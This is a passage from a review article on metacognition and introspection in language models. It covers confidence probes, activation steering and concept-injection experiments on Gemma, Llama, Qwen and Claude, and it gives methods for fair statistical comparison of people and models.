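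In the reporting task, the model saw labeled sentences and then predicted the label of a new one. The prompt described the label as a score of activation in the model's "brain" but did not explain how to compute it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the direction related to morality, and higher for early principal components than for later ones. A classifier with direct access to the activations did much better, so the model reported only part of what its activations contained.

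In the control tasks, the model had to imitate one of the labels. When it wrote its own sentence, its activations moved in the requested direction, as expected if it wrote a more moral or less moral sentence. In another version, the researchers supplied the sentence and measured whether the instruction still changed the activations. The activations did change, but by much less.

Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control a small part of their activations. They don't claim to have found metacognitive abilities beyond those involved in ordinary learning from examples. In their view, the advantage of the method is that it specifies exactly which internal process the model has to report.

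In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to conflicting beliefs. They might tell a model that the capital of France is New York, then ask it for the capital of France. While the model reasoned about its answer, they took its activations and inserted them into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in those activations. They measured a belief's dominance as the share of layers and steps in which it was present.

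Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B saw 30 questions labelled by whether their dominance score was low, middle or high, then predicted the labels of other questions. On factual questions, the models were right between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time, while Llama was barely above chance.

The researchers also tested whether these predictions depended on the model's internal state. They left the text of each question unchanged and added activations that represented the false answer, so a model that relied only on the visible text would not have changed its ratings. On factual questions, Gemma rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and the true answer's as high in 23%, down from 35%. Llama's ratings also shifted clearly on factual questions, but not on the pronoun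 sentences.

### What the words alone can predict

A label that comes from a model's activations may still be easy to predict from the text. Sentences about helping people will tend to fall on one side of a morality direction, so anyone who sees enough examples can work out the pattern. Singh and colleagues tested for this in both sets of experiments.

They first repeated the reporting task of Li, Xiong and colleagues, but randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe on them. The probe therefore learned an arbitrary direction unrelated to morality. The new labels it produced still came from the model's activations, so a model with access to those activations could in principle predict them perfectly. But the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

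For the principal components, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the word representations that enter the model's first layer. These classifiers had no information about how the words related to each other in the sentence or what later layers computed. They still matched or beat the model's own predictions with similar numbers of examples.

They did the same for conflicting beliefs, using classifiers that saw only two names from each question. For the example about France, these might be "France" and "Rome", the false answer. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on factual questions.

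| | Llama: true answer | Llama: false answer | Gemma: true answer | Gemma: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Classifier: subject and false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Classifier: true and false answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The classifiers did at least as well in every column, even though their input did not show that the question contained a false claim. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers relied on a simple cue, such as how common a name is. A model's answers about famous places might be harder to change than its answers about obscure ones.

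The comparison shows that the names contain enough information to match the models' accuracy, so the original accuracy is no evidence of privileged access. However, the classifiers learned from about 450 questions, while the models had 30 examples, so the comparison doesn't show that 30 examples are enough to find the pattern from names alone.

The injection experiment is harder to dismiss because the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be estimating the label from the names in the question, and that injecting a representation of one of those names would disturb the estimate. The change in ratings shows that the injected representation had an effect, as it would in any other task, but not that the model was monitoring its beliefs. This explanation fits the results as well as the original one. A useful control would inject a representation of a city unrelated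 to the question. If the ratings for "Rome" rose just as much after an injection of "Madrid", they would not be tracking the belief.

Another weakness of the shuffled-label test is that the labels define a direction with no meaning, and nobody would expect a person to report the activity of an arbitrary set of neurons. A model could fail this test and still have good access to states that matter, such as doubt about an answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a better version of the task. That version would need a meaningful state of the model that an observer can't infer from the text, which is hard to arrange.

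Training may produce abilities that these models lacked. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models can be fine-tuned to report low-level internal signals, using a task that let the researchers check whether the signal caused the report. The researchers note that their results are not evidence for or against privileged access in models without fine-tuning. They add that testing for it in their task would require training a different model to predict the same reports.

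### One sentence, fifty turns

Aoki and colleagues tried to remove the clues in the text by keeping the model's output the same. They object that even when Li, Xiong and colleagues supplied the sentence, the model had seen labelled examples and might have been preparing to write something moral, so its activations could still reflect that plan.

In this version, the model has to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, without being told what the score measures. After each repetition, a probe reads the activations and estimates the probability, *p*, that the sentence is positive. In the first condition, the score is 100 × *p*, rounded down; in the second, it is 100 minus that number; in the third, it is random. A model that can control the relevant activations should raise *p* in the first condition and lower it in the second. Someone who reads only the conversation sees the same sentence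 50 times, each time with a score.

The study tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen3 models at five layers each, using one set of sentences each on sentiment, morality and factual truth. It measured both the activations and the model's own judgment of the sentence, such as "positive" or "negative", for a total of 120 comparisons. In the middle layer, the activations for the sentiment sentences drifted towards "positive" in all three conditions, including the one that rewarded the opposite.

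At the last turn, the first two conditions differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of the 120 comparisons. That is more than chance would explain, but the results were uneven. Qwen3 8B showed the difference in 19 of its 30 comparisons, and the larger Qwen3 32B in only 6. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45, and factual truth for 8. All the effects were small, with activations differing by less than half a standard deviation.

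The full results also count against deliberate control. Of the 60 comparisons that measured activations, 24 showed a significant shift in the right direction, but at least 11 showed an equally clear shift in the wrong one. The scores seem to have affected the activations without the model steering them towards its goal. A long run of high scores might make any sentence look a little more positive, much as praise would. To test this, the researchers could show the model scores from a session with a different sentence. These scores would look just as realistic but wouldn't depend on the model's current activations.

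Even when Aoki and colleagues told the models that a probe was scoring their activations, only 38 comparisons were significant and the effects remained small, so hiding the rule was not the main obstacle. But they didn't tell the models which feature the probe measured, so the models still had to work that out from the scores.

Aoki and colleagues designed the task so that success would be strong evidence of privileged control, but they accept that failure doesn't rule it out. A model might also be able to monitor a state that it can't change. Li, Xiong and colleagues point out that human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the brain, whereas these models had one conversation and no further training. A closer comparison with human neurofeedback would involve updating the model's weights in response to the scores, then testing whether the model could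 control its activations with a new sentence.

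## Looking inside the model for a separate evaluation

Most of the tests so far infer what happens inside a model from what it writes or chooses. Researchers who have a model's weights can also read its activations and change them while it runs. This lets them look for an evaluation separate from the answer and test whether the model uses it when asked how sure it is.

### Reading activations and changing them

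To build a probe, a researcher has a model answer several thousand questions, marks the answers, and records the activations at one token and layer as a list of numbers, *h*. The probe learns a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness.

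Probes often give more accurate confidence estimates than the model's own statements. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a small forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance were right only 70% of the time. But the comparison favours the probe, because the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong. Recalibrating the stated probabilities on the same answers would probably have closed some of the gap.

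Some of the "hidden knowledge" that probes find is also available from the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with what an observer could learn without internal access, including from the model's output margin, which is the gap between its scores for competing verdicts. That margin already contained most of the probes' advantage. The main problem was that the models' scores ranked answers well but the cut-off between verdicts was in the wrong place. The probes' remaining advantage, which no such correction could recover, was between 0.008 and 0.076 in AUROC.

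A model may also contain information that it never uses. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect whether a model's ongoing calculation used corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the result looked plausible. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict a small Qwen model's accuracy and another to predict its stated confidence. The probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, which suggests that the model's ratings made little use of the information about accuracy. But a second method of finding the directions gave a moderate positive similarity between them (0.26) when the model only rated its confidence, and a strong negative one (−0.63) when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, so conclusions drawn from these directions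 depend on the method and the prompt.

To learn whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it. Steering adds a direction to the activations,

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

where *v* might be the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, and *α* sets the strength. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Noising replaces them with an average over many questions, which removes whatever was specific to this one. If the rating changes, the altered activations influence it. The change does not reveal what those activations represent, and very strong steering can push a model into states that never occur in normal use.

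### When a model works out its confidence

Kumaran and colleagues used all of these methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, the study of Gemma 3 described at the beginning. They compared two hypotheses. The just-in-time hypothesis is that a model examines the question and answer to assess its confidence only when it has to state a rating. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that it evaluates the answer automatically, stores the result at a nearby token, and retrieves it when it has to state a rating.

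Gemma 3 27B first answered trivia questions, getting 77% of them right. A new prompt then showed it each question and its answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. The activations at the line break can't be a response to the instructions, which come later. The researchers compared them with the activations at the final colon, after which the model writes its rating.

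| Intervention | At the line break after the answer | At the colon before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Moves the rating, most at layers 21–25 | Moves the rating, most at layers 30–35 |
| Corrupt the answer, then patch in the original activations | Partly restores the rating, most at layer 25 | Restores it almost completely after layer 30 |
| Replace the activations with an average | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupts it after layer 30 |
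| Swap in activations from another question | Moves the rating towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Does the same at later layers |

The almost complete recovery at the colon is weak evidence of a separate evaluation, since the model turns the activations there directly into its rating. The order of the layers is more informative, and is consistent with an evaluation that forms at the line break and later moves to the colon. In the swap experiment, activations from a question with a similar rating left the rating roughly unchanged, so inserting another question's activations does not by itself explain the shift.

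None of the four interventions had any effect at the token immediately after the line break, even though a probe could decode both confidence and correctness from the activations there. Someone using only a probe might have concluded that the token was part of the mechanism.

Kumaran and colleagues also traced the route by blocking attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. These shares are modest, and with the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, possibly because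 the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe cached retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

The line break had the same role with ratings from 0 to 100, with maths problems and general-knowledge questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was weaker in Qwen. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes a reasoning trace, patching and swapping again pointed to the line break. Adding noise to that token alone had no clear effect, apparently because the trace held the same information in many places.

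### What a request for confidence adds

If the cached retrieval account is right, a model asked "How sure are you?" reports an evaluation it has already formed, so the monitoring behind the rating does not depend on the prompt. A longer reflection prompt could still affect monitoring if the model writes out its reasoning, which Gemma could not do here, because that reasoning gives it new material to evaluate.

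It is less certain that the evaluation forms while the model is answering in an ordinary conversation. Gemma rated answers that the researchers had placed in a new prompt, not ones it was writing. Kumaran and colleagues point out that this difference doesn't affect the activations, because they depend only on the preceding text, but that holds only if all of the preceding text is the same. The rating prompt began by introducing a question and an answer the model had given before, and someone who just wants to know the capital of Canada wouldn't begin that way. The introduction contains no request for a rating, but it draws attention to the answer, and some of the evaluation might be a response to it.

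### Is the stored evaluation second-order?

Kumaran and colleagues give two main reasons for favouring a second-order account. First, six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Second, steering, patching and noising the activations at the last token before the answer, which produce the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating.

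The 38% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ratings can vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. *Wired for Overconfidence*, for example, identifies a circuit that inflates confidence, and intervening on it improved calibration. Other results from the Gemma study are stronger evidence. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, nearly matching the 0.75 for average token probability. But the correlation between the ratings and the best combination of the token-probability measures was only 0.32. If the ratings were just a noisy copy of those probabilities, a correlation that low would have given them an AUROC of about 0.6, so they probably contain information about correctness that the token probabilities lack.

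This counts against the simplest first-order account but not against Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model, since Gemma has done more computing by the time it reaches the line break. Token probabilities also don't capture everything that went into choosing the answer. For instance, how much a model has learned about Canada could help produce "Ottawa" and separately raise the rating.

Another objection is that a stored state can vary with the correctness of an answer without being an evaluation of it. Singh and colleagues mention the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms. Calling its shape a representation of temperature explains little unless something uses it as one.

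There is fairly good evidence that models use the activations at the line break. These activations influence ratings, and a follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), links them to error detection and correction. Models first judged whether their own answer was right and then tried to correct it. The activations predicted which errors a model would detect, even after controlling for its stated confidence. They also predicted which errors it could correct, which none of the behavioural measures did. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring these activations also restored error detection.

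The state works as an evaluation, but possibly of a statement more than of the model's own thinking, much as a student might reread her exam answer rather than remember that she guessed. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as a judgment of how well the question and answer fit together. "Ottawa fits this question" is a claim about Canada, and a model could make it about anyone's answer. The paper's results also suggest that the state evaluates the statement, since the evaluation drew on the words of the answer and not on the model's state just before it produced them.

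As a check, testers could tell the model that another model wrote the answer. If activations at the line break predicted and controlled the ratings just as well, the evaluation would be monitoring only in the ordinary sense, which requires neither privileged access nor a representation of the process that produced the answer.

Neuroscientists have also asked whether confidence comes from the same signal as the decision or from a separate one. Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen reported in 2009 that neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys carried information about both a decision and the confidence in it, which fits a first-order account. Evidence for a separate signal comes from a 2014 study in which Stephen Fleming and colleagues tested seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The patients made visual judgments as accurately as healthy people,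 but their confidence tracked whether they were right much less closely. Their confidence in memory judgments was normal, so the damage had not simply made them careless with rating scales.

The Gemma experiments can't provide an equivalent, because the researchers altered the activations after the answers were fixed. An equivalent experiment would disable the evaluation while a model is still working on a problem, then test whether only its confidence judgments get worse and its answers stay as good as before. Even a separate evaluation can be biased, as Kumaran and colleagues note. After making a choice, people often become more confident in it than the evidence warrants.

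### Injecting a thought

A model can evaluate an answer well just by reading it, so studies of confidence have trouble showing that it has access to anything beyond the text. Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers alter the model's activations, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model whether it detects anything.

Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported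 an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of the injection trials at the best combination of strength and layer, with the layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Opus 4.1 detected random patterns less often, in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were injected at a much greater strength.

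Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected concept because naming the concept proves little by itself. If researchers push a model towards the word "bread" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with that word. To say whether an injection has occurred, the model has to do more than complete the sentence this way. An injection could also make the model more inclined to say yes to any question, but in Lindsey's tests it did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. He acknowledges that his experiments offer only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state.

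Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to everyday monitoring. He inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended. Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. But the injection might instead have made "bread" seem to fit the conversation, and so look less like a mistake.

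### Injection or suggestion?

In Lindsey's design, an injection makes the model's state unusual, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials on which only the text was odd. In this condition, which they called "gaslight", the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

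They could not run the test on Claude because only Anthropic can access its activations. With the original two options, injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But the models also often reported an injection on gaslight trials, partly because the question offered no better description of what had happened.

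Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, for manipulation through the text. Llama then performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original pattern and failed the three-way test.

These models' reports evidently don't single out changes to their activations, but the models could still have a monitor. A person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing whether a drug, a song or a bad night caused it, and Singh and colleagues themselves say that a genuine monitor could detect a signal without identifying its source. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, go further and reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. They consider detecting an anomaly introspective if the anomaly lies inside the model,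 causes the report, and reaches the report by more than direct translation into words.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. The text of an ordinary injection trial contains no sign of the change, so a model that detects it has at least a minimal form of privileged access. The gaslight trials undermine the further claim that the model recognises that its own activations were changed.

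### Noticing that something changed, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected the injection in 4% to 54% of coherent replies and Llama in 4% to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, though the two had only 80 trials without an injection in total. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

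Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. A model with partial access to the concept should make near misses, such as "ocean" for "river". Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its replies, and its right ones came later, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen named the right concept much less often for injections at middle and later layers.

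Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without access to its content, and that they name the right concept only when continued steering makes them talk about it. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, Lindsey's requirement that a model name the concept makes the test harder without making it a better test of access.

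Their controls also show that a bias towards yes is harder to rule out than it seemed from Lindsey's unrelated questions. When the control questions also mentioned injected thoughts, the models often answered yes to those too. At many layers, they reported an injection in another model as often as in themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands on 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16%. At such layers, it reported injections in itself more often than it gave either of these answers. Some detection remains after allowing for the bias, but less than the raw rate suggests.

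### How detection works

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection, using a separately trained approximation that breaks the model's activity into many simpler features. Some of these features, called gates, promote the answer "No" by default. A very large number of weak "evidence carriers", each sensitive to changes in a particular direction, suppress the gates. If an injection activates enough carriers to overcome the default, the model reports an injection.

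Interventions support this account. When the researchers returned the leading gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate activity from injection trials into trials without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The features involved in naming the concept were mostly different and were in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

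The circuit does more than link certain concepts to the word "yes". For nearly a quarter of the pairs of easily detected concepts that the researchers tested, changes in opposite directions along the same line both triggered detection, which a single yes-direction could not do. This partly provides the first kind of evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for, a response to many kinds of abnormality. But the gates seem to be involved in saying no, since many of them also respond to text in which somebody answers a question negatively. A mechanism that weakens "No" whenever something disturbs the model's processing might explain both Qwen's imaginary hands and its correct detections, without having to represent the disturbance as the model's own.

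Zou and colleagues designed a task in which answering yes doesn't help. The model sees ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They score its first token, before it can draw on anything it has written. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3 4B was right on 54% of injection trials, Llama 3.1 8B on 44% and Gemma 3 12B on 66%.

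These rates come from the concepts that worked best in preliminary tests, so they do not describe injections in general. Performance on unaltered trials was also inconsistent. Llama correctly answered "none" 97% of the time with one set of labels and 13% with another. Still, the text was identical wherever the injection occurred, so the models must have used internal information to locate it.

Much of the models' reporting of an injection's position depended on two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the models reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position they named. The researchers then set the middle-layer heads to their outputs from an injection at one word and the later heads to their outputs from an injection at another. The models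 named the later heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the middle-layer heads' word on 3% to 5%.

Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no individual attention head that mattered much in their larger Gemma model. The tasks may explain the difference, since pointing to a word requires the model to carry information from that word to the end of the prompt. Neither account identifies a state that the model uses to hedge a claim, recheck a step, or do anything else besides answer the experimenter's question.

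### Why one prompt can miss what another reveals

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model reported an injection on 0.3% of trials. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had merely encouraged the model to claim introspective powers, false alarms should have risen more.

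The middle layers showed clear signs of detection even when the model denied any injection, but these faded in the last layers. Training may be one reason for the denials. When Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma's activations the direction responsible for refusing requests, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single pattern to add to the activations. It raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used to train it, without any false alarms.

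But training also makes the reports informative. Before its later stages of training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the reports became informative through training on pairs of better and worse replies, because training to imitate good replies was not enough.

A model that denies noticing an injected change under one prompt may therefore report it accurately under another, just as Gemma gave confidence ratings only when asked. Testers should try several prompts before concluding that a model can't detect a change. They also need to run every prompt without an injection, because a higher detection rate means little if false alarms rise with it.

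## Designing a fair comparison between people and models

A comparison between people and models has to use tests that both can take, such as answering questions, rating the answers, declining some questions and correcting mistakes. This rules out injecting concepts, which can't be done in a human brain. Even tests that both can take can easily be unfair. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may start each question with no memory of the last. The model may also answer so many more questions correctly than the participants that its confidence scores look better for that reason alone.

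### Choosing tasks that both can do

The task should be neither too easy nor too hard for either group, because confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones if nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A published psychology test already has results for people, but the model was probably trained on the test and its answers.

Memorised questions distort metacognitive scores as well as accuracy. If a model has memorised half the questions, it can separate its right answers from its wrong ones quite well by giving the familiar half higher confidence ratings. People who have never seen any of the questions can't do this.

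A good score on a familiar test may also drop sharply after a trivial change. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of whether GPT-4 could infer a person's false belief. The model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. Lin recommends writing new items and comparing versions that ask the same thing in different words. A large gap in scores between versions suggests that the model is retrieving answers from its training data.

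### Giving both groups the same test

People and the model should get the same instructions, examples, rating scale, question order and feedback. Even then, the shared wording can keep one group from showing an ability it has. Lin describes a study in which GPT-4 failed a test about social blunders when asked whether a character knew something, but passed when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know. The first wording apparently led it to avoid any answer that wasn't nearly certain. Rewriting the prompt until the model does well, while giving people the first draft, helps only the model. It is fairer to write several wordings beforehand and use all of them with both groups.

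Memory is harder to equalise. By her fortieth question, a participant has a sense of how hard the test is and remembers how she has been using the scale. If she gets feedback, she also knows roughly how often she is right. A model that receives each question in a new conversation has none of this information. If people are better calibrated, it may be because only they had a chance to adjust.

One solution is to keep the whole session in the model's conversation, including its earlier answers, ratings and feedback. This gives the model a perfect written record, which people don't have because they forget, although Lin warns that early material can drop out of a very long conversation. Another solution is to give each person only a few questions, in random order and without feedback, so that there is little history to use. Running the model both with and without the history shows how much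 the history affects its results.

Some differences will remain, such as a person's time limit, which has no exact equivalent for a model, although a cap on tokens comes close. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, how much time they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Studies of metacognition should report at least these details.

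### Counting people, runs and questions

A model can take the same test a thousand times, so it is easy to mistake a large number of answers for a large sample. Suppose a model answers 100 questions 20 times each and gets 90% right. Its answers to the same question tend to agree, so these 2,000 answers contain much less information than answers to 2,000 different questions would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

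1 + ρ(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.7, the design effect is 14.3, and the 2,000 answers are worth about 140 independent ones. The standard error of the model's accuracy is then 2.5 percentage points, not 0.7. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, endorses a simple remedy, which is to average the runs for each question and compute the standard error from those averages.

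Treating the 20 runs as 20 participants is also a mistake, because they all come from one model with the same training. For this reason, *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) questions whether one model can stand in for many people in a word-finding task. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) says that separate runs may be independent samples of what one model tends to write, but that counting them as people makes confidence intervals too narrow.

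Pooling the variation among people with the variation among a model's runs also distorts effect sizes. Suppose people have an average AUROC of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the model's runs average 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference is 0.4 of the human standard deviation. Using the pooled standard deviation raises it to 0.55, only because the model's runs resemble each other. It is clearer to treat the model as one individual and report where it falls among the participants. If their scores follow a bell curve, the model would score higher than about two-thirds of them.

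A study needs many models to support a claim about models in general. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models alone. Even panels of 11 to 20 models are small. According to *GYROval*, with panels of that size, a statistical test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time.

### Matching accuracy

If the participants got 70% of the questions right and the model got 90%, the gap would distort a comparison of their sensitivity, and measures of efficiency correct for it only partly. The most direct solution is to give the model harder questions, so that it also scores 70%.

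The tester could write 1,000 new questions in the same format and have the model answer and rate each one in 20 separate runs. The tester would use the first ten runs only to choose, say, 200 questions on which the model averages 70%, and would take all the scores from the other ten.

An extreme case shows why the runs must be split. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of getting each of the 1,000 questions right, so that none is harder than another. Over ten runs, it will by chance get about 57 of the questions right exactly seven times. If a tester selects those 57, the model's score on them will be 70% in the original runs but about 90% in new ones. If the model rates every answer at 90%, it will also appear 20 points overconfident in the original runs, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

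Real sets contain questions that are hard for the model, so accuracy will usually rise in the new runs, but by less. If it rises to 75%, the tester shouldn't discard questions until it falls to 70%, because that would use the same runs to choose questions and to score the model. The tester can instead use the first ten runs to choose a slightly harder set, then collect new runs for scoring. Likewise, if the tester wants easier questions for people, the tester should use half of the participants to choose the questions and score only the other half.

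Test builders often select questions by observed errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) included a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. If every model had a 98% chance of answering correctly on each run, a question would still qualify a third of the time. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the 20 answers used to select a question would exaggerate how often models fail on it.

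A drawback of matching accuracy is that people and the model no longer answer the same questions. An average of 70% can come from very different mixtures of easy and hard questions. If the model gets half its questions right every time and the other half right 40% of the time, it can reach an AUROC of 0.86 by recognising which kind of question it has. If the questions given to people are all equally hard, recognising difficulty gives them an AUROC of only 0.50. The two sets should therefore match in how much their difficulty varies as well as in average accuracy.

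Questions that are hard for a model may also include traps, where a wrong answer looks right. Traps lower anyone's sensitivity, so it helps to have some people answer the model's questions too, even if they do badly.

Reporting results on both the shared and the matched questions is safer than relying on either set alone. Suppose people have an AUROC of 0.72, while the model has 0.80 on the shared questions and 0.68 on the harder, matched ones. The model's lead on the shared questions could then come entirely from knowing more. But its deficit on the matched questions could come from the questions themselves, so it would not show that people monitor better.

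### A profile instead of a total

A metacognitive profile reports each component of metacognition separately. For each one, the tester enters an estimate and a 95% interval for each group. The values in the people's column are for the average person.

| Component | Measure | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before answering | AUROC of ratings given before the answer | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
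| Confidence afterwards | AUROC of ratings given after the answer | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
| Bias | Average confidence minus accuracy | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
| Efficiency | M-ratio, on two-choice tasks only | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
| Regulation through choices | Accuracy on accepted questions minus accuracy on declined ones | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
| Error correction | Accuracy gained after a request to check, minus the gain from a plain second attempt | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
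| Learning from feedback | Drop in calibration error over the session, with feedback minus without | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
| Privileged access | AUROC of the subject's own ratings minus that of an outside observer's | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |

Rating a question before answering it can change the answer, so predictions and later confidence ratings should come from different questions. To test for privileged access, the same human and AI outside observers should judge the answers of both people and models. Otherwise a model could seem to have more inside information than people only because its observer was worse at judging answers.

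If the eight rows were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about a third of the time. Lin recommends naming one or a few main comparisons before collecting data, correcting for the number of tests among them, and labelling the rest as exploratory.

Adding the rows into one score would discard most of what the tester learned. A model with ratings that separate right from wrong answers but never affect its choices could get the same total as a model that has useless ratings but reliably corrects its mistakes. An editor deciding which answers to recheck would want the first model, while someone leaving a model to work unsupervised might prefer the second. Bias shouldn't be summed, because its best value is zero and overconfidence in one task can cancel underconfidence in another.

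Upreti and colleagues make a similar case for AI agents, proposing five separate scores because a total doesn't show where a long task went wrong. Their score for metacognitive monitoring includes whether an agent notices a failure without being asked and whether it uses more computing on harder tasks. They also suggest including tasks with no solution. They report no test results for the proposal, but noticing failures unprompted would be worth adding as a row, because every request to check is a hint that something may be wrong.

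### Does a score mean the same thing in both groups?

Even after all this, a rating of "very sure" may mean something different for people than for a model. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for when a rating means the same thing in both groups. On a scale with steps, this requires people and models to switch from "fairly sure" to "very sure" at the same level of underlying confidence. Lin considers evidence of invariance necessary before interpreting a difference in average scores between people and models as a difference in the underlying trait.

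It is hard to ensure that the same rating reflects the same inner confidence in people and models, and some scores depend on this more than others. AUROC uses only the order of each subject's ratings, so the two groups can move from one rating to the next at different levels of confidence, though information is lost when a subject uses only two ratings. Percentages also have a shared meaning, so anyone who says 90% and is right 70% of the time is overconfident in what they report, whatever their internal state. A tester can therefore compare reported bias across the groups without assuming that equal ratings reflect equal inner confidence.

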